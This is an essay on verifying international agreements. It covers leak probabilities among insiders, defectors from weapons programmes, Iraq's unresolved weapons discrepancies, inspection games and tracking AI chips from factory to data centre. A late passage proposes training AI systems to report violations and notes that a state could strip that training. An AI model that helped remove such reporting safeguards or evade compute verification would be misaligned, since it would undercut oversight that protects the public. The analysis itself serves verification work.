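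The formula's assumptions mostly make the inspectors' chances look better than they are. People in one building share the same bosses and guards, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. Suppose half of all secret projects control their staff so tightly that nobody ever talks, and p is 0.2 per cent in the rest. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a leak from 300 people falls from 59 to 42 per cent, and adding more staff could never raise it above 50 per cent.

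Many of the 300 may not know what they are working on. An electrician can see that a building uses a lot of power without knowing what the machines do. If only 30 people understand enough to recognise a violation, N is 30.

Governments also have to believe the insider's report. If they dismiss half of all true reports, the 59 per cent falls to 36 per cent. They may believe only part of a report, as they did with the Iraqi defector Hussein Kamel in 1995.

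Silence is therefore weak evidence of compliance. If 300 people would know about a violation and p is 0.1 per cent, three years of silence should lower the probability a government assigns to one from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. With Grimes's highest figure for p, it should fall only to 26 per cent.

### What insiders brought out

American officials visited Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre, in the 1960s without finding its underground plant for separating plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, who worked there as a technician until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs, described the plant to *The Sunday Times* in 1986. The newspaper asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked in Britain's weapons programme, to question him at length, and showed his material to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. Both men found his evidence credible.

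Vanunu's production figures were less certain than his photographs. He reported that Israel was producing about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the newspaper's experts inferred that it had 100 to 200 weapons. A reactor produces roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 40 kilograms a year would require about 110 megawatts running all year. Israel had described the reactor as having about a quarter of that power. Either Israel had enlarged the reactor or Vanunu's figure was too high, and many later estimates of the arsenal are lower. Israel had not joined the treaty that would have banned the weapons. Its agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the article appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

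In August 2002 an exile group revealed Iran's Natanz site but mistook its purpose, saying Iran was building a plant there to make nuclear fuel. That December an American research institute concluded from commercial satellite images that the site was probably for enrichment. IAEA officials saw the centrifuges in February 2003. Once outsiders had a location they could photograph, the source of the group's tip mattered little.

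The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger and stayed secret for longer. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and banned such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

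Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He said the Soviet biological weapons programme was about ten times larger than Western agencies had thought and had worked on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned up the sites and answered questions evasively, but the visitors saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for medicine.

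Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped to organise that concealment. He moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted to the programme, and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. In 1995 American officials visited a plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek had once run, and found ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Some of his later claims about engineered viruses remain unconfirmed, and Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

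If Biopreparat employed an average of 10,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik left, his was the first major defection in about 150,000 person-years. That suggests a p of roughly 0.0007 per cent, near the bottom of Grimes's range. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, so the rate among those who understood the whole programme was probably higher.

### False and planted reports

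An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence around 2000 that Iraq had built germ-weapon factories on trucks. American analysts relied on German accounts of what he said. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly used, but the analysts decided the wall was a disguise. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had made the story up.

A source's record is also a poor guide to whether its next claim is true. In 2015 the group that had revealed Natanz said it had found another secret site, near Tehran, and published a photograph of what it said was the site's steel door. Arms-control researchers found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sold safes.

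Even rare false accusations can outnumber true ones when most states comply. Suppose five states in a hundred are violating an agreement, and insiders expose three of them. If five of the 95 states that comply are also falsely accused, only three of the eight reports are true. Inspectors therefore need details they can test, such as a location, an invoice or a serial number, and should test as many as possible before the accused state learns of the report. A second source helps only if it did not get the story from the first.

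Interviews can expose false accounts when the questions cover things nobody thought to rehearse. Suppose inspectors separately ask two engineers five questions about ordinary events at work, each with four plausible answers. If the engineers are inventing their answers, they will agree on one or two by chance. Honest engineers whose memories match 80 per cent of the time will agree on about four. One contradiction therefore proves little, but several should prompt a closer look at the records. Engineers who are lying can best avoid contradicting each other by claiming to have forgotten.

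### The people behind an AI model

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for agreements on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. States could set these three up quickly, but the technical layers still need years of work. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. One specialist told the researchers that the United States has only 100 to 200 people working on hardware security, so inspectors could plausibly offer most of the leading ones a chance to talk.

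To show how many people might know of a violation, Baker and colleagues counted the names credited on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, of which 85, 222 and 712 respectively were listed as core contributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives counts for newer models. The last two columns apply the leak formula over three years, generously assuming that everyone listed would know.

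| Model | Contributors listed | Leak chance if p is 0.1% | If p is 0.0245% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1,254 | 98% | 60% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 80% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 470 | 76% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 287 | 58% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | 45% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | 40% | 12% |

Companies define contributors differently, and their contributor lists leave out many of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who might notice an undeclared data centre. But a secret project could be smaller than a commercial one. The draft treaty's commentary cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model.

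### A safe way to report

Encrypted messages give an employee little protection if the state has tampered with their computer or put a camera behind their desk. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors secure a building near the developer's offices, and that the developer regularly send all relevant staff there. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a visit doesn't reveal who talked. The inspectors can check publications and test people's knowledge to confirm that the developer has sent the right staff. If it sends impostors, any of them could report the deception.

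An employee could read the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. An engineer who has never heard of a violation might still notice that the declaration lists only half the chips she used last spring. Inspectors can compare what different employees report, which partly solves the problem of staff who each know only a fragment.

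The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, excluding model weights, data and code. Whistleblowers could receive asylum and money, with the money paid only after independent confirmation, to discourage false reports. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their tips.

Equal visits hide who spoke, but the content of a report may still identify its source. If only five people knew about a hidden room, the state has five suspects as soon as inspectors ask to see it. The proposal also lets a developer learn from its staff whether inspectors pressed them for trade secrets, and a state could use the same conversation to find out what the staff told inspectors.

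The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a violation. But its clause protecting whistleblowers' identities conflicts with another that requires the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Unless the first clause overrides the second, a Chinese engineer's report would go to the Chinese government. A challenge inspection would also need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own site.

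Interviews raise a similar conflict. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead calls for neutral settings and safety guarantees. A government has good reason to worry that foreign inspectors will recruit its scientists, but few scientists will report their government with one of its officials present. An outside observer acceptable to both sides might be a compromise.

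Intelligence services can work without such arrangements. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would have to accept findings they could not fully check, since agencies usually forbid partners to pass on shared intelligence without permission and often withhold its source.

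### Looking for covert projects

An agreement might also restrict research into better AI methods, which produces even less visible evidence than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would depend heavily on information from people. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for governments to know who many of them are.

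Scher lists eight measures against covert projects, roughly in order of promise:

1. Whistleblower channels with rewards and asylum
2. Intelligence on known high-risk people and organisations
3. Intelligence to discover unknown ones
4. Interviews with researchers and officials
5. International search warrants
6. Public orders from leaders that nobody may join a secret project, even if a superior tells them to
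7. Lie detection
8. Sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters or as buyers of chips

Lie detectors would produce mostly false alarms. If five people in a staff of 300 were hiding something, a test that caught 80 per cent of liars and wrongly failed 15 per cent of honest people would flag four liars and about 44 others. Scher accepts that polygraphs are unreliable and would use them only to prompt further inquiry. Stings could make recruiting for a secret project risky, because any job offer might come from an inspector. They would be less effective against a government that staffs the project with scientists it already employs. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression.

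*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or human intelligence. The paper notes that smaller facilities leave fewer traces for physical searches to find and employ fewer people who could provide information.

### Pressure and automation

A state that is willing to imprison informants can lower both p and N by picking a few loyal people, watching them constantly and keeping their families at home. Asylum is no use to an engineer who cannot leave, so regular visits to a protected building matter more than a promise of refuge. But the state has to agree to those visits, and it can leave the members of a secret project off the list of visitors. Inspectors might notice if a well-known researcher stopped publishing and never appeared, but they would be less likely to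 notice the absence of someone unknown.

Automation lowers N, the number of people in the project, without any coercion. If AI systems replace nine-tenths of a 300-person project, the chance of a leak in three years falls from 59 to 9 per cent. It would return to 59 per cent only if each remaining person became ten times as likely to talk. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as managers, overseers and data-centre staff. Scher expects that a secret project may eventually need only chips and a capable model, and for that reason considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

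AI systems could also become informants. Inspectors could monitor them more closely than would be acceptable with people, at least on declared chips, and an agreement could require developers to train them to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could remove that training, but Baker and colleagues point out that the people who removed it would know about the violation. If two engineers could remove it, though, the requirement would add only two people who might disclose the violation.

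## Judging an unresolved discrepancy: Iraq and the rules for decision

Inspectors may hear the truth from an insider and still be unable to confirm it. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. He was almost entirely right, but Iraq could not prove it. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, largely because they believed Iraq still had the weapons it could not account for.

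### Destruction without witnesses

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared part of its chemical arsenal and hid the rest, along with its entire biological programme. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a list by the UN inspectors of the time, gives Iraq's account that Kamel ordered staff in early July to get rid of the hidden items, and that they did so that summer with no inspectors present. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork.

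Inspectors later found bomb fragments and live anthrax at the places Iraq named. These finds showed that Iraq had destroyed something there, but not how much.

Iraq also converted its main germ-weapons plant, Al Hakam, to look civilian. By early 1995 the inspectors had overwhelming evidence of a biological programme, and in July Iraq admitted making the agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel defected a month later, Iraq admitted that it had done that too and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm. American and British leaders often cited what his defection had revealed about the old programmes, but rarely mentioned his statement that the weapons were gone.

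Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC. In March 2003, UNMOVIC listed about 100 open issues in 29 groups, covering missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological agents. The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues were unresolved as of December 1998.

### The 6,500 bombs

Iraq had made or bought more than 30,000 aerial bombs for chemical or biological use. It declared that its air force had used 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document gave the figure as 13,000. If the document was right, Iraq should have had 6,500 more bombs left than its declaration implied. Blix (2003), the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* that those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

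An inspector found the document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi officials immediately took it from her. When Iraq finally handed over the document, it said the officer who compiled it had left out three air bases whose records were lost in 1991. This would explain the gap only if those three bases had used a third of all the bombs. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and whereabouts and was still reviewing the explanation in March 2003.

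The figure of 6,500 bombs was the difference between two Iraqi accounts of a war that had ended 15 years earlier. Nobody had seen the bombs, and one of the accounts may have been incomplete.

### The 10,000 litres of anthrax

The inspectors had even less to go on for anthrax, so they estimated how much Iraq could have made from its equipment and supplies.

| Basis of the estimate | Anthrax made (litres) |
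|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| Missing growth media, the nutrients that bacteria feed on | 15,000–25,000 |
| Capacity of the fermenters | 22,000–39,000 |
| UNMOVIC's estimate: the declared amount plus 7,000 litres | About 15,400 |

UNMOVIC had several reasons to add 7,000 litres. It had information it called credible that Iraq's total stock of germ agents in January 1991 was that much larger than declared. Earlier inspectors had found traces of anthrax in fermenters at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and a scientist there said the fermenters had been running that January. Those fermenters and the ones at Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 litres in two weeks. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

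UNMOVIC also believed Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam before the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. By then the plant's staff were expecting inspectors at any time, so they were unlikely to have brought the anthrax back. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

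Most of this reasoning was sound, but the last step was weak. Even if Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam, it could have destroyed it somewhere else.

### What the searchers found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004. Its key findings, *Regime Strategic Intent*, conclude that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and report no credible signs of later production. The group studied 11 depots with possible links to chemical weapons and found other plausible explanations for the activity that had looked suspicious from outside. There had been no chemical weapons activity at the depot that analysts had considered the strongest case.

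The searchers did recover 53 chemical munitions, all apparently from before the 1991 war, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Detailed Preliminary Assessment of Chemical Weapons Findings*. One was a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb.

Rihab Taha, who had run Iraq's work on bacteria, told interrogators that her staff had moved anthrax from Al Hakam in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces, according to Fox News (2015). Later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it on the grounds nearby. The Washington Times (2005) reports that they were too frightened to tell the regime they had dumped anthrax within sight of a palace, so for years they denied that the missing anthrax had existed.

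UNMOVIC had therefore been right that the anthrax had left Al Hakam and that Iraq's story was false. The staff had lied to hide an embarrassing disposal site, but their lies looked the same as lies told to hide a stock of anthrax.

Taha was a prisoner with good reason to play down her role, and the group could not fully confirm her account. *Biological Warfare*, the germ-weapons volume of the group's report, says that Iraq "probably" destroyed its bulk agent but that the group had no clear record of how. Iraq had declared 157 germ bombs, and the group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132. Investigators could not account for the other 25, even with control of the country, its archives and its scientists.

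### Why "unaccounted for" became "hidden"

A gap in a country's weapons records is evidence of hidden weapons only if such a gap is more likely when there are hidden weapons than when there are none. In Iraq it was likely in both cases. Suppose a government that was hiding weapons would have shown gaps like these 95 per cent of the time, and one that had secretly destroyed them 85 per cent of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of hidden weapons only to 53 per cent. Syria's records had a similar gap, over missing bombs, and the inspectors' doubts in that case proved justified.

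The missing quantities were so large because a material balance gives only the most that could be missing. Nobody had measured what Iraq destroyed, so a cautious inspector could subtract very little for destruction, and almost everything Iraq might ever have made was still counted as missing.

Some people then treated this upper limit as an actual stockpile. A list of questions from January 2003, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, included a request for evidence of what had happened to 26,000 litres of anthrax. Nobody had shown that Iraq ever made that much, which was slightly more than the highest estimate based on growth media and about three times what Iraq had declared.

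Iraq's behaviour made it believable that it was still hiding weapons. It had lied about its entire biological weapons programme for four years. In its declaration of December 2002, it left out a table showing that it had imported about 650 kilograms of growth media and renumbered the pages, which Blix thought was deliberate. Saddam also told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran, so he had a reason to avoid looking completely disarmed.

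The Security Council's resolutions had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to present its weapons or show that they were gone. Iraq broke its obligations by failing to do so. Governments often confused this breach with the separate question of whether the weapons existed, but Blix distinguished between them. In January 2003 he told the Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. In his last report that June, he said that nobody should conclude that something exists just because it is unaccounted for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003).

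The new searches should also have counted as some evidence that Iraq had no hidden stock of agent. Inspectors visited about 400 sites in less than four months and found no such stock, only a few empty rocket warheads. But leaders who were sure that Iraq was good at hiding things thought the inspectors had little chance of finding a stock even if it existed, so the failure to find one hardly changed their minds.

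### How much detection is enough to deter

The detection probability needed to deter a state depends on what it could gain or lose by cheating. Suppose it gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. With a detection probability of P, cheating is worth (1 − P)G − PL on average. The state has no reason to cheat if

P ≥ G / (G + L)

If a state gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, a detection probability of 20 per cent is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If the loss is only 0.25, the probability must be 80 per cent. If the state has one hidden store among 120 possible sites, and inspectors always recognise it when they visit, they need to visit 24 sites chosen at random in the first case and 96 in the second.

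A state that violates an agreement is punished only if other governments act. If inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but governments respond to only half of the violations detected, the state faces a 30 per cent chance of punishment. That would deter it if the loss from punishment were four times the gain from the violation, but not if the two were equal.

The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it gained. If it keeps the gain and pays a penalty, P has to be at least G/L, and no amount of inspection is enough when the penalty is smaller than the gain. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, even though a building of that size was almost certain to be noticed. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four well-known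 violations, concludes that Soviet leaders expected a response they could live with. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar only after years of American pressure and a change of leadership in Moscow.

Koch and colleagues find that in three of their four cases, the violator cared far more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. They admit that their sample is skewed because they chose only agreements that someone had broken. Iraq may be a partial success for deterrence. The Iraq Survey Group attributes the lack of new chemical weapons after 1991 to Saddam's wish to end sanctions or his fear of attack if anyone found them. Outsiders could not see that he had been deterred.

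### When both sides choose

The threshold is calculated for a fixed P, but inspectors decide how often to visit, and the state takes that into account when deciding whether to cheat. Game theorists study both choices together in models called inspection games.

Suppose a visit always exposes a violation. The inspecting side loses 1 point for each visit and 20 for each violation it misses, so it does best to visit every time if the state cheats more than 5 per cent of the time, and never to visit if the state cheats less. The state gains 1 point if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught, so it does best to cheat whenever the chance of a visit is below 20 per cent and to comply when the chance is higher. Neither side can safely settle on one choice, so in the stable outcome the inspectors visit at random 20 per cent of the time and the state cheats 5 per cent of the time.

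In this game, heavier penalties save the inspectors money but do not reduce cheating. If the state's loss rises from 4 to 9, the inspectors need to visit only 10 per cent of the time, but the state still cheats 5 per cent of the time, because that rate depends on the inspectors' costs.

Inspectors can do better by announcing their strategy in advance and binding themselves to it, an approach the mathematician Michael Maschler analysed in 1966. In this example, a binding promise to visit slightly more than 20 per cent of the time would remove the state's reason to cheat. The promise has to be binding because once the state is complying, the inspectors will be tempted to save the cost of the visits. A treaty can help by fixing the number of inspections, as would a separate budget for them.

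Inspectors with a limited number of visits also have to decide when to use them. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, studied this problem in 1962. If a treaty allows one visit in two years and the inspectors use it in the first, the state can cheat safely in the second. Suppose that catching a violation is worth 1 to the inspectors, missing one is worth -1, and compliance is worth 0. Their best plan is to use the visit in the first year with probability 1/3 and otherwise save it for the second.

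### How often an alarm is right

Imagine that inspectors check 1,000 states, 5 per cent of which are violating an agreement. The inspectors detect 90 per cent of the violations but also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the states that comply.

| | Violating | Complying |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | 50 | 950 |
| Alarms | 45 | 95 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are right. Detecting every violation would raise this share only to 34 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. Inspectors who want defensible accusations should therefore usually work on false alarms first.

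A second test of the states that failed the first would also help. If it were as good as the first and its errors were independent, a state that failed both would be guilty 81 per cent of the time. The tests in Iraq were not independent. When UN inspectors asked for records of the bombs, the anthrax and the growth media, Iraq repeatedly answered that it had destroyed the files, and several gaps with the same cause are not much more incriminating than one.

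Given Iraq's history, five per cent would have been too low a starting estimate of the probability of a violation. An alarm is more likely to be right when a government already strongly suspects a violation, but most of the government's confidence then comes from what it believed before the inspectors arrived.

### Any violation, or one that matters

A government also has to decide what it wants the inspectors to prove. Under a strict standard, any breach counts, whereas the American standard of effective verification requires only that a militarily significant violation be detected in time to respond.

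Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile shows how the two standards differ. The UN allowed Iraq missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and this one had flown 183 kilometres in a test. That made it a violation under the strict standard, but probably not under the other, because an extra 33 kilometres would hardly have changed the military balance in the region.

The age of a missing weapon also affects how serious the discrepancy is. UNMOVIC found that mustard agent in Iraqi shells was still very pure after 12 years, whereas Iraq's sarin fell below the country's own minimum purity within 3 to 12 months. The 550 mustard shells that Iraq could not account for were therefore a more serious concern than a much larger number of old sarin rockets, even though a strict count of missing items would have ranked the rockets as worse.

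The strict standard is easier to apply consistently and stops a state from testing how much it can get away with, but it also means accusing a state of a violation over every lost shell. A standard of military significance avoids that, but it lets governments that would prefer not to act dismiss each new breach as too small. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1985 study of verification, argues that judging such evidence is subjective and inseparable from the political mood.

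Inspectors have to find a violation while there is still time to respond, so the faster it grows, the smaller it must be when they find it. Suppose 100 hidden warheads would be dangerous and the other side needs two years to respond. If the cheating state adds 20 warheads a year, inspectors have to discover the programme before it reaches 60, but if it adds 40 a year, they have to discover it before it reaches 20.

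### Why low limits are harder to verify

Each hidden weapon matters more when permitted arsenals are small. Suppose a hidden stock becomes significant at 10 per cent of the permitted number, and inspectors have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each hidden warhead.

| Warheads permitted | Smallest significant hidden stock | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | Over 99% |
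| 300 | 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% |

The inspectors are equally skilled in every row, but a dangerous violation becomes smaller and easier to hide as the limit falls. Under a complete ban, one hidden warhead would give its owner a monopoly, and these inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A state that agrees to deep cuts therefore needs better verification, or some other protection such as the ability to rebuild quickly.

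Iraq was allowed no chemical or biological weapons. The Security Council left no margin for error, so even a small discrepancy in a huge and badly documented arsenal could count as a possible violation.

### After detection

In his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a state thinking of cheating considers how the other side would respond to a violation as well as whether inspectors would detect it. The state can foresee that a democracy may hesitate to respond because the evidence is disputed, voters do not want to pay for new weapons, or leaders would have to admit that their treaty had failed.

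Evidence is seldom conclusive, so governments need responses that suit different levels of doubt. If W is the cost of acting against an innocent state and M is the cost of failing to act against a guilty one, they should act when the probability of a violation is at least

W / (W + M)

With invented costs, this gives a ladder of responses:

| Response | W | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
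| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Make an extra inspection | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Suspend benefits under the agreement | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Impose economic sanctions | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Use force | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The single alarm in the earlier example, which was right about one time in three, would justify an extra inspection but no penalty. Governments will disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do. In 2003 American leaders thought that leaving a hidden Iraqi arsenal alone would be disastrous, which made M very large and lowered the level of proof they required for war. But M also depends on a government's other options. Blix argued that inspectors could have contained any threat from Iraq while they finished their work, and in that case waiting would have done little harm.

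Less severe responses worked for the Al Samoud 2 missile. In January 2003 UNMOVIC asked Iraq to stop flight tests. An expert panel reviewed the missile in February, the UN ordered its destruction, and Iraq began destroying its stock in early March. Inspectors could see and count the missiles, so Iraq had a clear way to comply.

UNMOVIC set out what Iraq could do to resolve each open issue, partly so that nobody could keep raising the requirements. For the anthrax, it asked for the stock itself or credible evidence of its destruction, but Iraq had no stock to present and little usable evidence. In February 2003 Iraq began digging up old germ bombs, and by early March it had recovered eight whole bombs and 94 base plates. UNMOVIC doubted that the digging would settle the matter, because germ bombs and chemical bombs had identical-looking base plates. It suggested that strict monitoring of Iraq's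 factories and laboratories could compensate for questions that could not be resolved. Such monitoring would have made a new stock harder to produce, though it would not have found an old one.

Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the most likely violations in advance and decide how they would respond, since knowing that a plan exists may deter a potential cheat. They also think the threat of force may be the most effective way to get a regime to comply if it accepted an agreement under duress. Yet they judge that the American and British air strikes of December 1998, meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, did more harm than good. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, and governments had to judge it mainly from intelligence reports and old lists of missing weapons.

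## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data centre

UNMOVIC had to estimate Iraq's anthrax from its fermenters and supplies of yeast extract because no outsider had measured the anthrax when Iraq made it. Inspectors could account for AI chips much more accurately if they began counting at the factory, but no government has yet asked them to. No agreement in force limits AI chips or the computing power a country may use.

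The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and their presidents met in Shenzhen in November. President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

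### Why proposals count chips

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, so an agreement could limit how many a single training run may use. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. If an H100 does 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for training, a developer who wants to reach the limit in 100 days needs this many:

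| Limit on a training run | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 |

A developer willing to wait a year would need only about a quarter as many.

These numbers serve the same purpose as the significant quantity for nuclear material. Losing track of 10,000 chips would hardly matter under the loosest limit, but under the strictest, those chips would be enough for 34 forbidden runs at once.

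Counting chips is also attractive because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today.

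### Chips and bomb material

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They can be counted individually and given serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to the pipes of the plants that process it. Most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old, so their makers should still have the sales records, whereas the American plutonium account had to go back to 1944.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
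|---|---|---|
| How inspectors measure it | By weight and composition, with some error | By counting |
| Normal owners | Governments and licensed companies | Cloud companies, laboratories, universities, start-ups |
| What gives it away in storage | Weak radiation | Nothing |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | Several years |
| World stock | Changes slowly | Growing fast |

The rest of the comparison is less encouraging, because possessing AI chips is weaker evidence of a violation than possessing plutonium. A private individual with 8 kilograms of plutonium would be an immediate suspect, but a company with 300 AI chips probably has an ordinary business use for them.

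The accounts go out of date quickly because the stock of chips is growing. If the stock doubles, a 1 per cent error amounts to twice as many chips, while better training methods may reduce the number needed to train a dangerous model.

China also makes its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column that gives no source for the figure. These chips may be less powerful than Nvidia's, but an agreement that left them out would leave a large number of AI chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

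### Following a chip

The count would start with wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints chips. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and reports that 30 per cent of the 600,000 chips were faulty. If the real share was 25 per cent, the factory has 30,000 unrecorded good chips.

Inspectors could watch the tests and have the factory destroy its faulty chips in front of them. They could also check the chip count against the memory makers' sales. If each finished chip needs six stacks of memory, anyone using the 30,000 hidden chips would have to obtain 180,000 stacks without any of the three manufacturers recording them.

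Each good chip would then go into a registry with its serial number, type, owner and location. The chip would also contain a cryptographic key, a secret number for signing messages. Anyone could check a signature against the registry, but forging one would require the key. As with untagged missiles, a single unregistered chip would be a violation wherever inspectors found it.

When a chip changes hands, both buyer and seller would report the transfer. If the seller reported 2,000 chips and the buyer 1,800, inspectors would know which transfer to investigate. Matching reports do not rule out diversion, because the two parties may be working together. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes an American indictment of several employees of Supermicro, a server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to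 a company that passed many of them on to China. That company's paperwork might have matched Supermicro's, even though the company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought.

Someone therefore has to check the chips in person. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This count does not show where the missing chips, roughly 50,000, are, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

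Inspectors can detect large numbers of missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose the registry lists 50,000 chips at a data centre, but 1,000 of them are elsewhere. By the sampling rule for drums, inspectors need to look for only 115 randomly chosen serial numbers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 290 chips are gone, enough for one run at the strictest limit, they need to look for 396. They should have each sampled chip sign a message while they watch, since a serial number on a label is easy to copy.

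Inspectors need to track broken chips as carefully as working ones. If a country with a million chips says that 5 per cent fail each year, it could write off 50,000 a year, some of which might still work. Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses, and inspectors then struggled to confirm how many were gone. That is a good reason to require owners to hand in failed chips.

### Timing the reply

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so many proposals add a remote check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

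distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from there.

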